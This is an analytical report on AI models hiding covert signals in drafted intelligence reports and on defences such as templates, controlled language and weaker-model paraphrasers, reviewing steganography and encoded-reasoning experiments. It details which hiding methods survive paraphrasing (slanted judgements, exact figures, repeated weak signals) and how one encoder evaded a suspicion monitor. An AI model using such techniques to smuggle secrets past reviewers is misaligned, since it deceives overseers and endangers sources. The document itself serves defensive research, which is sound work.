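> The depot is at grid 482 917. On 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were there. The time was approximately 0620. This quantity is unusual for this site.

Both versions give the same facts and appear to follow the rules above.

| Choice in the truck report | Effect of STE |
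|---|---|
| "about 0620" or "approximately 0620" | Removes it, because "about" cannot mean "approximately" |
| "were at", "have gathered at" or "were standing at" | Leaves only "were at", because of the rules on tenses and "-ing" words |
| "trucks", "lorries" or "cargo vehicles" | Leaves it open unless the agency's own word list selects one |
| Order of the time, number and position | Leaves 6 orders |
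| Where one sentence ends and the next begins | Leaves up to 8 divisions |
| "10 to 14" or "approximately 12" | Leaves it open, because this is a choice of content |

The report has four pieces of information (time, number, position and the judgement that the quantity is unusual). After each piece except the last, the drafter can end the sentence or continue it, which gives the eight divisions. Together with the six orders, this makes 48 versions, or 5.6 bits. A few would be too awkward to pass, but if the agency's list also allowed all three names for the vehicles, the total would rise to 7.2 bits. That is still far less than the nearly 40 bits that the wording of ordinary prose of this length could hold at Dreyer and Marcu's rate.

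STE is therefore not a canonical form. Its rules exclude some texts but still allow more than one version of the same content. An agency could add rules that fix the order of the facts and put each fact in its own sentence, but by then it would have written most of a template.

Enforcing the rules is also difficult. A program can easily count the words in a sentence and compare each one with a list, but it has more trouble telling whether "fall" refers to gravity or to a decrease. A guard that checked only the spelling of each word would let through many uses that the dictionary forbids. Companies sell tools that check for STE, some of which use AI, but ASD does not certify any of them.

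### Why it suits maintenance better than analysis

ASD says that STE is not intended for general-purpose writing, such as international correspondence. Some of its restrictions would only inconvenience an intelligence analyst, who could write that oil production "decreased" but not that it "fell". Others would make it harder to state the evidence accurately.

The rule on the passive voice is awkward because agencies often have to conceal who did something. "The trucks were detected at 0620" protects the source, but STE would not permit it, since the agency knows what detected them. The active version, "A radio intercept detected the trucks", reveals the source. The writer could instead put "The trucks were at the depot", but that presents a detection as an established fact. This matters because, under Directive 203, analysts should describe the quality of their sources and separate information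 from judgement.

Without the present perfect, a report may also fail to show whether something is still true. "Trucks have blocked the road" suggests that the road is still blocked, but "Trucks blocked the road" does not. A patrol choosing a route would need another sentence to know whether the road was still blocked.

Analysis also depends on qualifications, and short sentences tend to separate them from the claims they qualify. The following judgement has 28 words, so STE would require the writer to split it: "The trucks will likely move north tonight if the bridge is open, although this judgement rests on one source and a similar group stayed in place in March." Someone who forwarded only the first of the resulting sentences would pass on the prediction without the doubts. Splitting the judgement also gives the drafter another choice about where to divide the text.

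Users of STE can add technical nouns and verbs, but most of Directive 203's probability terms contain adjectives or adverbs. If a term such as "highly improbable" is not already approved in the dictionary, the agency would need an exception to the standard.

Simplified Technical English may be more useful to the people who write templates. They could use its dictionary and sentence rules to make the fixed text clear to readers with limited English, and an AI drafter would not choose any of those words. An analyst would separately write any argument that did not fit the template.

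## Paraphrasing by a weaker model: the 2023 measurement

Some reports need free prose, because they make an argument or describe something that no template foresaw. An agency can let an AI drafter write that prose and have a second model, a paraphraser, rewrite it before release. The paraphraser keeps the meaning and discards the original wording, so a signal hidden in the phrasing should disappear. Given the tearline about the trucks, it might return:

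> Around 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were at the depot (grid 482 917), which is not normal for this site.

During the Second World War, censors opened many soldiers' letters home and reworded them to destroy any hidden message without changing the apparent one, according to *Steganography using the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)* (2013). Legend has it that one such letter drew the reply "Is father dead or deceased?", showing that the exact word had mattered. Specialists call such a censor an active warden, and *Perfectly Secure Steganography* treats the warden's changes as noise on a communication channel.

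### Why the paraphraser has to be independent

Roger and Greenblatt argue that a paraphraser must be too weak to read and preserve the hidden message. One of their prompts told the paraphraser to keep all the information in a text, and a model that could read the message might treat it as part of that information. A model that shared the drafter's aims might keep it on purpose. So they had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's answers, to imitate an older, trusted model rewriting the work of a newer one that is not fully trusted. They expected quality to hold up because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing it.

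*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) mentions in a footnote that a weak paraphraser might miss important things. A copy of the suspect model, used instead, might collude with the original.

An honest copy would be very useful, as a formula from Roger and Greenblatt shows. Suppose a draft hides n bits somewhere fairly conspicuous, such as in an odd name, and the paraphraser and the intended reader each spot a given bit with probability q, independently of each other. A bit gets through when the reader spots it and the paraphraser does not, so on average about nq(1 − q) bits survive. With 30 bits and q = 1/2, that is 7.5 bits. If the paraphraser always spotted exactly what the reader did, an honest one would remove everything and a dishonest one would let everything through. An agency that cannot tell whether its copy is honest is safer with a model too weak to collude.

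The paraphraser's word choices can also carry information. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, prompted a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text unrelated to that animal. They then trained another model on the paraphrases, and its preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Detecting the trait this way requires training a model on many paraphrases, so these results do not prove that a single report would reveal much. They are still a good reason to give the paraphraser only the draft and never the intercept, so that its wording cannot leak secrets that are not in the draft.

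The drafter should also not choose which rewrite is released. If it could pick one of eight, it would regain 3 bits of choice.

### How the experiment worked

Roger and Greenblatt used 256 general instructions, such as a request to describe the benefits of exercise, and 254 mathematics questions. For each one, an encoder wrote an answer with a random message hidden in it, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message from the rewrite. They tried six ways of hiding the message.

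The paraphraser worked from one of two prompts. With the first, it had to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. With the second, it also received the original question and had to keep only what was relevant to answering it. In both cases it picked its words partly at random. This probably helps, because a drafter with its own copy of a fully predictable paraphraser could search for a draft that would produce a particular paraphrase.

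To count the bits that got through, they measured f, the fraction of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. For messages of n bits, they estimated the capacity as

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The two subtracted terms are the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the message. For long messages, the result is close to f times n. If 8% of 30-bit messages arrive intact, the capacity is about 2 bits per answer.

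This formula treats a message with any error as completely scrambled, so it understates the capacity. A decoder that always got exactly one of the 30 bits wrong would score zero, although about 25 bits of information would have been transmitted. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and found that the choice did not affect their results much, so the understatement was probably small for the methods they tested.

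To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer from another model. The score was the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the new answer. On the mathematics questions, they scored only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct.

### What got through, and what it cost

Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost every method fell below 2 bits, and only the methods that damaged quality most got more than 1 bit through. Roger and Greenblatt note in a companion post that the answers were around 750 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer comes to 2.7 bits per thousand bytes, the source of the paper's headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. By comparison, the estimate based on the entropy of ordinary prose was about 600 bits for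 the same amount of text.

The headline figure is for a paraphraser that was given the question. The paraphraser removed substantially more hidden information when it had the question, especially when the message was hidden in material that the answer did not need. A released report is often not written in answer to a question, but someone who requests a tearline must state its intended use, and an agency could give that statement to the paraphraser.

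Paraphrasing barely reduced quality on the mathematics questions. Roger and Greenblatt checked whether GPT-3.5 was just solving the problems again. They had it write new reasoning to match GPT-4's final answer, and they tried several similar substitutes for paraphrasing. The paraphrases scored better than all of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

Paraphrasing lowered quality by 8% on the general instructions, even when the draft contained no hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt expect it to do more harm where exact wording matters. Exact wording often matters in intelligence reports. A paraphraser that changed "likely" to "there is a good chance" would replace a term that has a stated probability range with one that has none. An agency could avoid this by having a program insert the probability terms after the rewrite.

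The scores are also a poor guide to errors of fact. In one of the paper's examples, the draft gives 1/52 times 1/4 as 1/20, and the paraphrase changes the answer to 1/208. The new answer happens to be right, but a model that changes numbers without being asked could also turn 14 trucks into 40. The originator therefore has to review the paraphrase, because checking only the draft would miss errors the paraphraser introduced.

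Using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost, at October 2023 prices, and about 50% to the time. Neither increase would matter much for a report of a few sentences.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte means

The figure is the best result among the methods Roger and Greenblatt tried. It would be an upper limit only if no drafter could do better.

The 2023 paper gives reasons why a model might do worse than the encoders and decoders it tested. These could run programs and call language models without limit, and the two sides agreed on a scheme beforehand. A model drafting a report might have none of these advantages. But a model trained with long reinforcement learning might find regularities in language that people have not noticed, and this possibility is more serious with newer models than it was in 2023.

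The researchers left out methods that exploit weaknesses of one particular paraphraser, such as including instructions in a draft that make the paraphraser copy a passage word for word. They reasoned that whoever deploys the defence can fix such weaknesses by training the paraphraser after the drafter is finished. An agency that used an ordinary model with a short prompt, as the researchers did, would not have that protection.

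At 3 bits per kilobyte, the 60-word truck report of about 360 bytes could carry 1.1 bits. The true figure might be nearer 2, because a method that hides its message in one sentence may hide as much in a short text as in a long one. Both figures are far below the 85 bits or more in free prose and close to the 1 bit left in the templated summary.

But the average can mislead, because a capacity of 2 bits per answer could mean that a little information gets through every time or that a whole 30-bit message gets through in 8% of cases. Thirty bits are enough for an eight-digit map reference, so in the second case about one report in twelve would deliver the complete reference. The reader would not know which report was correct. If the drafter kept sending the same reference, though, the correct version would appear on average twice in about 25 reports, and wrong versions would almost never match.

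### A noisy channel and a removed choice

A canonical form removes the choice that carried a hidden signal, whereas a paraphraser only makes the signal less reliable. The difference matters most over many reports, because an unreliable signal can still get through if it is repeated.

Suppose a drafter uses one choice of wording in each report to signal whether the agency can read a certain unit's radio traffic. After paraphrasing, a reader on the low side guesses the signal correctly 60% of the time, so one report carries only about 0.03 bits of information. But the fact stays the same from week to week, so the drafter can repeat the signal. A reader who takes the majority of 101 guesses will be right about 98% of the time.

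If a program always prints "were at" for the trucks, whatever verb the drafter chose, the released text is the same whether the drafter meant yes or no. The reader therefore still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, even after 101 reports or 10,000.

Computer security specialists drew this distinction long before language models. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explains it for programs that leak information through shared parts of a computer, such as memory. Extra activity on the machine adds noise, but the sender can use an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so the receiver can repair mistakes. The message then arrives reliably but more slowly. Splitting the memory into fixed parts, one for each level of secrecy, closes the leak, though it may slow the machine down.

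Under the American guidelines that Gligor describes, closing a leak was preferable to slowing it, but developers could ignore leaks below 0.1 bits per second. That is 8,640 bits a day, as much as nearly 8,000 paraphrased truck reports would leak. Paraphrasing would easily meet this standard, but Gligor acknowledges that no specific policy justified the number. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, had already argued that many applications should not tolerate even slow leaks. Their stricter view suits released reports better, because a single bit can reveal a source.

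Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting how much text a reader can take in at once. If hidden information gets through at 2 bits per kilobyte and a model can read only 100 kilobytes, it receives at most 200 bits, too few to explain a complicated software flaw. This works for an AI system whose memory its owner controls, but it would not work against a person on the low side who files every report. Even 200 bits would hold seven map references. Roger and Greenblatt also acknowledge that a low rate does not protect against harm when one bit is enough, for example when AI systems need only a signal to act together.

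*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) gives an example of a weakened signal that is still useful when combined across many texts. It describes marks hidden in a collection of text that can later reveal whether someone trained a model on it. Paraphrasing the whole collection left only 31% of the marks, but detection fell only from 0.902 to 0.864, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this partly to marks in the texts' topics, which paraphrasing keeps, so detection drew on surviving content as well as accumulated traces of wording.

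Removing a choice also has a weakness, since it leaves the other choices open. In *A balloon effect* (2026), researchers gave models a hidden trait, had them write in formats such as lists of numbers, and banned the outputs that revealed the trait. A new telltale feature appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format. When they banned a name, it came back in fragments, and then as two-letter prefixes. A format that fixes the verb but leaves the order of the facts open might move the signal to the order. The promise of zero bits therefore holds only when the form fixes everything the drafter could vary.

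### What a weaker model cannot rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt describe two kinds of text that a weaker model cannot paraphrase adequately. With the first kind, the paraphraser understands the text but cannot produce a good substitute. For instance, the drafter could send a signal through its choice of an unusual example to illustrate an abstract idea, and the paraphraser may not know another example that fits. Their extreme case is a large prime number for use in encryption. The paraphraser might suspect that the number hides something but be unable to generate a new one.

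In the second case, the paraphraser is not capable enough to identify which parts of the text it can safely change. Swapping two steps in a computer program may be harmless or may break it, and only someone who understands the whole program can tell which. The safe course is to keep the original order, which also preserves any signal in it.

A map reference is much like the prime number, because a paraphraser without the intercept cannot tell which digits of a one-metre position are guesswork and has to keep them all. All 13.3 bits that the drafter can hide there therefore survive, about 12 times what the 3-bit rate allows for the whole report. That rate comes from answers to instructions and mathematics questions, so it is a poor guide to text full of exact figures.

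Their remedy is to have an evaluator penalise drafts that are hard to paraphrase. It could mark down a draft for using an unusual example when a standard one exists, such as the first on the relevant Wikipedia page, or for using a prime number that does not come from a common library. For the truck report, it could reject any position given more precisely than to the nearest 100 metres. Each of these is in effect a tie-break rule that brings the prose closer to a fixed form.

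A simple version, in which GPT-3.5 scored how suspicious each answer looked, caught the most blatant methods. But when one method checked its own answers first and replaced the suspicious ones with ordinary answers, it got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser without penalty and with only a small loss of quality.

### Paraphrasers from another model family

A weaker model from the same developer may still share habits with the drafter, as the cipher experiment with GPT-4.1 suggested. A paraphraser from a different family seems safer, but no published test appears to vary only the family.

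The 2023 experiment comes closest to testing a paraphraser from a different model family. Two of the six methods required access to the drafter's internal probabilities, so for those Roger and Greenblatt used Meta's Llama 2 as the drafter and had GPT-3.5 rewrite its answers. With the question in the prompt, almost no hidden information survived the rewriting. However, GPT-3.5 was the stronger model, and the methods differed from those used with GPT-4, so it is unclear how much the change of family helped.

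Later work has mostly used a paraphraser from the same model family as the writer. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 samples of reasoning by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model trained on the paraphrases did about as well at mathematics as one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reasoning did not depend on a hidden code. Because there was probably no code to remove, the test provides little evidence of how well the paraphraser would have removed one, and Anthropic acknowledges that paraphrasing may not always do so. In 2026, Anwar and colleagues planted signals in texts, and several survived paraphrasing, but they used the same base model to write and paraphrase the texts.

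*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes training a model with one paraphraser and deploying it with a "maximally different" one, in the hope that a code that survives the first will fail against the second. Models trained against a paraphraser have learned to get signals through it, so the precaution is reasonable. An agency could at least keep its release paraphraser out of the drafter's training. The Pentagon already has access to models from several companies, so it could also have one company's model write the draft and another's rewrite it. The two models might still share habits, since developers train on much of the same public text.

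## Signals that survive paraphrasing: the 2026 loan-summary experiment

The 2023 rate of about 3 bits per kilobyte is an overall figure, so it gives little idea of which kinds of signal a paraphraser removes. Anwar and colleagues tested which kinds it removes using summaries of loan applications. Each summary secretly conveyed whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The researchers hid this fact in six ways, two each in layout, wording and content.

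### Six ways to hide one fact

For each signal, the researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to work as both drafter and decoder. The drafter wrote summaries that carried the signal, and the decoder read a summary and decided whether to accept or reject the application. The two roles ran separately, so the decoder received only the text of the summary.

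In this artificial data, the applicant's nationality alone determined the correct decision, and the decision suggested by the applicant's finances matched it in only about 70% of cases. A decoder could therefore be right about 70% of the time from the finances alone, or every time by reading the signal. All six decoders scored 100% on the original summaries.

The layout signals were heading capitalisation and list style. The wording signals were the choice between two words for a person's work and the choice between active and passive sentences. The content signals were whether the summary included doubts and risk categories that had no basis in the application, and whether it interpreted the applicant's education and occupation favourably or unfavourably. The drafter of an intelligence report has similar choices, and could describe the same trucks as a routine delivery or as preparation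 for a move.

An ordinary copy of the same Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each signal. The researchers tried two prompts and repeated the test with three random seeds. In the mild prompt, adapted from one Anthropic had used, they told the paraphraser to standardise the phrasing but keep the structure and every detail. In the aggressive prompt, they warned that the text might hide information in its form. They told the paraphraser to preserve every fact but choose its own words and sentence breaks, and its own order where order did not matter.

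### What each prompt removed

The table gives the decoder's accuracy, which should be read against the 70% that the finances alone allow.

| Signal | Kind | Original | Mild prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation of headings | Layout | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | Layout | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Word for the applicant's work | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% |
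| Unfounded doubts and risk categories | Content | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Slanted reading of education and occupation | Content | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild prompt defeated only the signal in active and passive sentences. It weakened the signal in the word for the applicant's work and left the other four almost unchanged. Surprisingly, the list signal survived even though the prompt banned bullet points and asked for a consistent numbered format. But the prompt also told the paraphraser to keep the exact structure of the original, and the model may have given that instruction more weight. A program that reformats every list would avoid this conflict.

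With the aggressive prompt, accuracy on the list signal fell to about the level achievable from the finances, and accuracy on the other layout and wording signals fell below that level. A score below 70% does not prove that the signal has gone. Anwar and colleagues trained each decoder on unparaphrased summaries and did not retrain it afterwards. A decoder trained to look for one cue may guess when that cue is missing, even though the finances are still in the text.

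The decoder's 38% accuracy is the most worrying result. If the paraphraser had only erased the cue, the decoder should have been right about half the time or more. It was wrong too often for chance, perhaps because the paraphraser tended to swap one word for the other. Someone who noticed this could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time. Reading the finances is still more accurate, but a decoder retrained on paraphrased summaries might use both the finances and the word choice. The table therefore shows only the minimum that a reader could recover.

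The researchers also trained a comparison reader on 1,500 ordinary summaries without a signal. It scored 68% on new ones, close to the expected limit. They call the decoder's advantage over this reader the steganographic gap. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points on the original summaries. After the aggressive paraphrase, it was still 42 and 30 points for the two content signals.

The capitalisation signal kept an advantage of 13 points, but this is probably misleading. The comparison reader scored only 48% on the original summaries with that signal, because they were longer and more hedged than the summaries it had trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, it scored 65%, which is higher than the decoder's 61%.

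### Why the content signals survived

The aggressive prompt reworded the content-signal summaries so heavily that between 68% and 83% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the paraphrases were new. But if a summary treats a master's degree as a concern, a faithful paraphrase must do the same.

This result is consistent with the 2023 measurement of 3 bits per kilobyte, which would leave room for a 1-bit signal in the published loan summaries, each about 1,000 characters long. It differs in reliability, because a slanted reading of education and occupation conveyed its bit every time, so a drafter would not need to repeat it. At one bit per report, 27 reports could deliver an eight-digit map reference.

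One of the two content signals would be easier for a reviewer to catch than the other. A reviewer who had the application could see that it contained no information about, say, the applicant's credit history, and could strike out any doubts about it. Doubts about missing information also misled the comparison reader, whose accuracy fell to 52%. The slanted reading is harder to reject because nine years in one job, for example, can show reliability or a lack of ambition, and the reviewer has no fact to settle which.

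People who were never told about a slant may also be able to detect it. When Anwar and colleagues gave an untrained model the summaries from their separate experiment with tone, it predicted the loan decision as accurately as the trained model did, at 88%. An adversary could therefore learn something from a drafter's slant without having any arrangement with the drafter.

### What the rewriting damaged

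For each signal, the Qwen model compared 100 original summaries with their paraphrases and judged whether the meaning had survived. It found damage in 0–6% of summaries with the mild prompt, depending on the signal, and in 12–24% with the aggressive prompt (16% overall).

Some of the errors were serious. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold increase. Another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". "Full-time" became "permanent", exact sums became vague ones, and some paraphrases added claims. In a truck report, similar errors could misstate a convoy's timing by hours or give the wrong size.

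The 16% figure is rough because the judge used the same base model as the drafter and the paraphraser, so it could have missed errors that the model was prone to make. The judge may also have been too strict. One published example of a summary counted as damaged keeps every sum of money, the percentage and the applicant's nine years in the job, and most of the changes are small differences in meaning.

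In a second test, which did not depend on the judge, the comparison reader assessed 2,000 ordinary summaries before and after paraphrasing. With the aggressive prompt, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on loans it should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on loans it should have accepted. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to vaguer wording that hid high expenses and shortfalls, making applicants look better. If a similar effect occurred in threat reports, paraphrasing would tend to make warnings milder, which is worse than adding errors in no particular direction.

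They also attribute the damage to the amount of rewriting. The comparison between prompts supports this, since the milder prompt changed less and did less damage. The differences among the six signals fit this explanation less well. The summaries with a signal in the word for work had the most new word pairs (84%) and the most damage (24%), but those with a slanted reading had almost as many new word pairs (83%) and only 14% damage. An agency might be able to reduce the damage without rewriting less, for example by having a program check that every number and unit in the draft reappears in the paraphrase.

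### How far the result reaches

A paraphraser built on a stronger base model would probably follow the formatting instructions more reliably and make fewer mistakes with figures, and a weaker one might do more damage. The choice of model should matter less for the slanted reading.

The signals were also unusually clean. The researchers used examples to train in each signal, gave it a single feature and used only summaries in which a program had confirmed that the feature was present. They acknowledge that signals that arise on their own during training may be fainter and easier to destroy. However, none of the six signals had adapted to a paraphraser. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting disrupted a code that AI agents had improvised, but agents whose messages were rewritten from the start still established communication over repeated exchanges.

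Loan summaries offer many opportunities for slant because they are meant to weigh an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. A three-line report of trucks at a depot offers fewer, while a long assessment of why the trucks are there might offer more, so the result probably applies better to analysis than to short factual warnings.

The paraphraser also had no description of the content signals. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) likewise found that signals in the pattern of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrasing better than signals in keywords, but that a paraphraser told which pattern to neutralise can remove much of that advantage. An agency will seldom know the pattern, and if it told the paraphraser to neutralise every evaluative remark instead, readers would lose the honest judgements too.

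### A paraphraser trained to expose a code

Anwar and colleagues had more success when they trained a paraphraser for the purpose, although on a toy task. A model trained to use code words for heads and tails had to follow a coin through a series of flips and write down which side was up after each one. A second model, which did not know the code, tried to work out the final side from these notes.

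They then trained a small Qwen model to paraphrase the notes. It earned a reward when the notes helped both readers equally, and a penalty when the paraphrase made the informed reader's answer worse. The penalty kept it from closing the gap by making the notes useless. The resulting paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap. Another, trained with the penalty but without the reward for closing the gap, left the code words in place in the published samples.

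The successful paraphraser translated the code words into plain "heads" and "tails", which the uninformed model could also read. This is useful for understanding a model's reasoning but dangerous as the last step before a release. If the phrasing of a report about trucks secretly meant that the source was an intercept, the paraphraser might write "intercept" in the report. It would work better as a detector on the classified network, where a reviewer could see the translated secret and stop the report.

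To train a paraphraser that cleans reports, the agency would have to reverse part of the training and penalise any text that still lets the informed reader recover the secret. That requires a model that can decode the hidden signal. The researchers had one because they had invented the code, and they tested the paraphraser on the same code it had trained against. An agency could plant its own codes for training, but the paraphraser might not remove a different one.

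### Anthropic's test for hidden reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model hides anything in its text. A reasoning model might hide information in the working it writes out before it answers. For example, a bulleted list could stand for one intermediate result and a numbered list for another, and the model could use this later on. Anthropic looked for such a code in samples of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working that had led to correct answers. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the samples, then trained one fresh copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Roger, one of the two researchers behind the 2023 measurement, wrote up the test.

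The copy that learned from paraphrases performed almost the same as the other copy. It should have done worse if the original wording had carried hidden information that helped. Copies of a smaller model did poorly when trained with no working, or with a count from 1 to 3,000 in its place, so the benefit of the working depended on its content and not just its length.

Anthropic has since used the method on a newer model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's safety documentation, reports that training on paraphrased reasoning again did not reduce performance, and that Anthropic took this as evidence against hidden communication in the reasoning.

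Anwar and colleagues object that this result could mean either that there was no code or that the code survived the paraphrase and passed to the new copy. Their own mild prompt, based on Anthropic's, left five of the six loan signals at least partly readable. They add that even if the samples contained a code, a fresh copy might fail to learn it. A drop in performance would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have damaged honest reasoning.

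Roger had raised several of these points himself. He added that a paraphrase might change the form in a reversible way, and that an unusual style could be harder for the new copy to learn. He tried to limit both problems by standardising the style and, as in 2023, adding some randomness to the paraphrase.

The objection is sound, but the test is still useful. Suppose the paraphraser broke only a fifth of a code's links and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. If the loss grows in proportion to the damage, breaking the whole code would lower accuracy by about 5 points, so a small drop still rules out a code that the model relies on heavily. This reasoning fails if the paraphraser breaks none of the code, as with the capitalisation signal and both content signals under the mild prompt. We don't know whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also have missed those signals, because it is a different model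 and was rewriting mathematics.

A more basic limitation for released reports is that the test measures whether a model needs a code to solve problems, and an agency needs to know whether a report gives away a secret. A drafter could reason entirely in plain language and still slant one sentence to signal that the source was an intercept.

The agency could test directly whether AI-drafted reports reveal that their information came from intercepts. It knows which of its past reports did, so it could train a model to guess this from the released text. If the model did clearly better on AI-drafted reports than on similar ones by human analysts, that would suggest a leak, deliberate or not. Like the steganographic gap, this check would detect only leaks of the particular secret being tested for.

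### The six signals in a strict template

Anwar and colleagues did not test a template, so its effect on their six signals has to be inferred from how templates work. Suppose a program prints the summary, and the model supplies only the values:

> Income: [amount] a year. Expenses: [amount] a year. Loan requested: [amount], or [percentage] of annual income. Occupation: [occupation], held for [number] years. Education: [level].

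Both layout signals disappear because the program decides how headings and lists look. Both wording signals also disappear, because a person chose the word for "occupation" and the grammar of every sentence before the model received any application.

The unfounded risk categories also disappear, because the model cannot add headings. If the bank wants a line on credit history, the program can print "not stated" in every summary where the application lacks that information. English and Welsh applicants with the same gaps in their applications then get "not stated" equally often.

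A program can also remove choices that are easy to mistake for facts. In one published summary, the applicant earns $64,279 and asks for $20,478, which the drafter described as "approximately 31.8%" of income. The percentage actually rounds to 31.9%, but few reviewers would object to either figure, and both paraphrases kept the drafter's. A program that calculated the percentage would always print the same figure.

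The slanted reading disappears too, but only because this template has no place for a judgement. Suppose the bank adds one:

> Effect of education and occupation on ability to repay: [favourable / neutral / unfavourable].

The drafter can now choose "favourable" for one nationality and "unfavourable" for the other, and the signal passes through intact. The template still limits the drafter to that one slot, whereas in free prose it could also slant its remarks on income, age and loan size. A rule that assigned a rating to each combination of education and occupation would remove the drafter's choice, but the bank would first have to decide what a master's degree implies about a warehouse supervisor's ability to repay a loan.

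## One report by every route: the cases compared

A bank can list in advance the judgements it wants in a loan summary, but an intelligence agency often can't do the same for its reports, because it doesn't know what the next intercept will contain. Suppose the intercept about the trucks also shows that four of them carry bridging equipment, which an analyst thinks may mean a river crossing. Suppose too that the originator is willing to release both points. The report might then look like this by each route.

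| Route | Released text |
|---|---|
| Free prose | About a dozen trucks, perhaps 14, had pulled into the depot at grid 482 917 by 0620 on 4 May. Four were hauling bridging equipment. The place is normally quiet, so the unit may be getting ready to cross the river. |
| Tearline | At about 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were at the depot at grid 482 917, which is unusual for this site. Four carried bridging equipment. This may mean a river crossing. Source: potentially credible. |
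| Coded message with remarks | `TIME/040620ZMAY// LOC/AB4823791764// VEH/TRUCK/12// ACT/ASSEMBLING// RMKS/UNUSUAL FOR SITE. FOUR CARRY BRIDGING EQUIPMENT. MAY MEAN RIVER CROSSING//` |
| Coded message without remarks, rounded | `TIME/040615ZMAY// LOC/AB482917// VEH/TRUCK/10-19// ACT/ASSEMBLING//` |
| Slot-filled summary | Between 0615 and 0630 on 4 May, 10 to 19 trucks were assembling in grid square 482 917. This is unusual for the site. The originator holds further releasable information on this event. |
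| Controlled language | At approximately 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks were at the depot at grid 482 917. This quantity is unusual for this site. Four trucks had bridging equipment. A river crossing is possible. |
| Paraphrased prose | Around 0620 on 4 May, 10 to 14 trucks, four of them with bridging equipment, were at the depot (grid 482 917). This is not normal for the site and points to a river crossing. |

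The rounded coded message and the slot-filled summary both omit the bridging equipment, which is probably the most important fact in the report, though the summary at least includes an instruction to ask for more. The coded message with remarks keeps the equipment, but in the remarks field, where a dishonest drafter has the most freedom. The paraphrase also keeps it, but changes "may mean" to "points to", a stronger judgement than the analyst made.

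### What each route closes and leaves open

In the next table, the entries for free prose, tearlines and paraphrased prose assume a length of 600 characters, or about 100 words, because a real report would usually give more context than these samples. The figures for coded fields and slots assume that someone compares each value with the intercept.

| Route | Choices it closes | Bits left | What the reader loses | Who or what the agency must trust | Typical failure |
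|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | None | About 370 | Nothing | The drafter | A reviewer reads for meaning and misses a signal in the wording |
| Tearline | False statements and recognisable clues to the source | About 370 | Details that could expose the source | The originator's reviewer | The drafter picks one of several true versions as a signal |
| Coded message with remarks | Layout, and wording outside the remarks | About 140 | Little, if the reader knows the codes | The reviewer of the remarks | The signal goes into the remarks |
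| Coded message without remarks | Layout and wording | About 20 | Judgements, and facts that have no code | Whoever compares the values with the intercept | The drafter hides data in digits that nobody knows |
| Coded message without remarks, rounded | Layout, wording and most choices of value | At most 3 | Judgements, facts that have no code, and some precision | Whoever compares the values with the intercept | The drafter forces an event into the nearest code |
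| Slot-filled summary | Layout, wording and most choices of value | 1 or 2 | Facts and judgements that have no slot | The template's author, and whoever compares the values | The summary is accurate but omits the main point |
| Controlled language | Most synonyms and many sentence patterns | Up to about 12, plus choices of content | Some qualifications, and ways to avoid naming a source | The checking software | The signal moves to the order of the facts or the sentence breaks |
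| Paraphrased prose | Most wording, but not reliably | About 2 in tests, with no known ceiling | Exact wording, and sometimes figures or the strength of a judgement | The paraphraser | A slant survives, or a tentative claim becomes a firm one |

The second bit in the slot-filled summary comes from the sentence about further information. Controlled language left about 7 bits in the earlier, shorter report, but the two new points give the drafter more to arrange. The drafter can put the four facts in any order and the two judgements in either order, and at each of five places it can end the sentence or continue it. That makes 1,536 versions, and three possible names for the vehicles raise the total to 4,608, or about 12 bits. Some of these versions would read too awkwardly to pass.

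### Why the bit counts are not like for like

The table does not show that paraphrased prose is at least as safe as a rounded coded message, because the 2 bits for prose are a test result that could be exceeded, while the 3 bits for the coded message are an upper limit.

The ceiling comes from counting the messages a reviewer would accept, so it holds for every hiding method, including any that nobody has thought of yet, however capable the drafter is. The count could still be wrong if it missed a choice, such as the order of the rows or the list of addresses. An auditor can look for missed choices by reading the format's rules.

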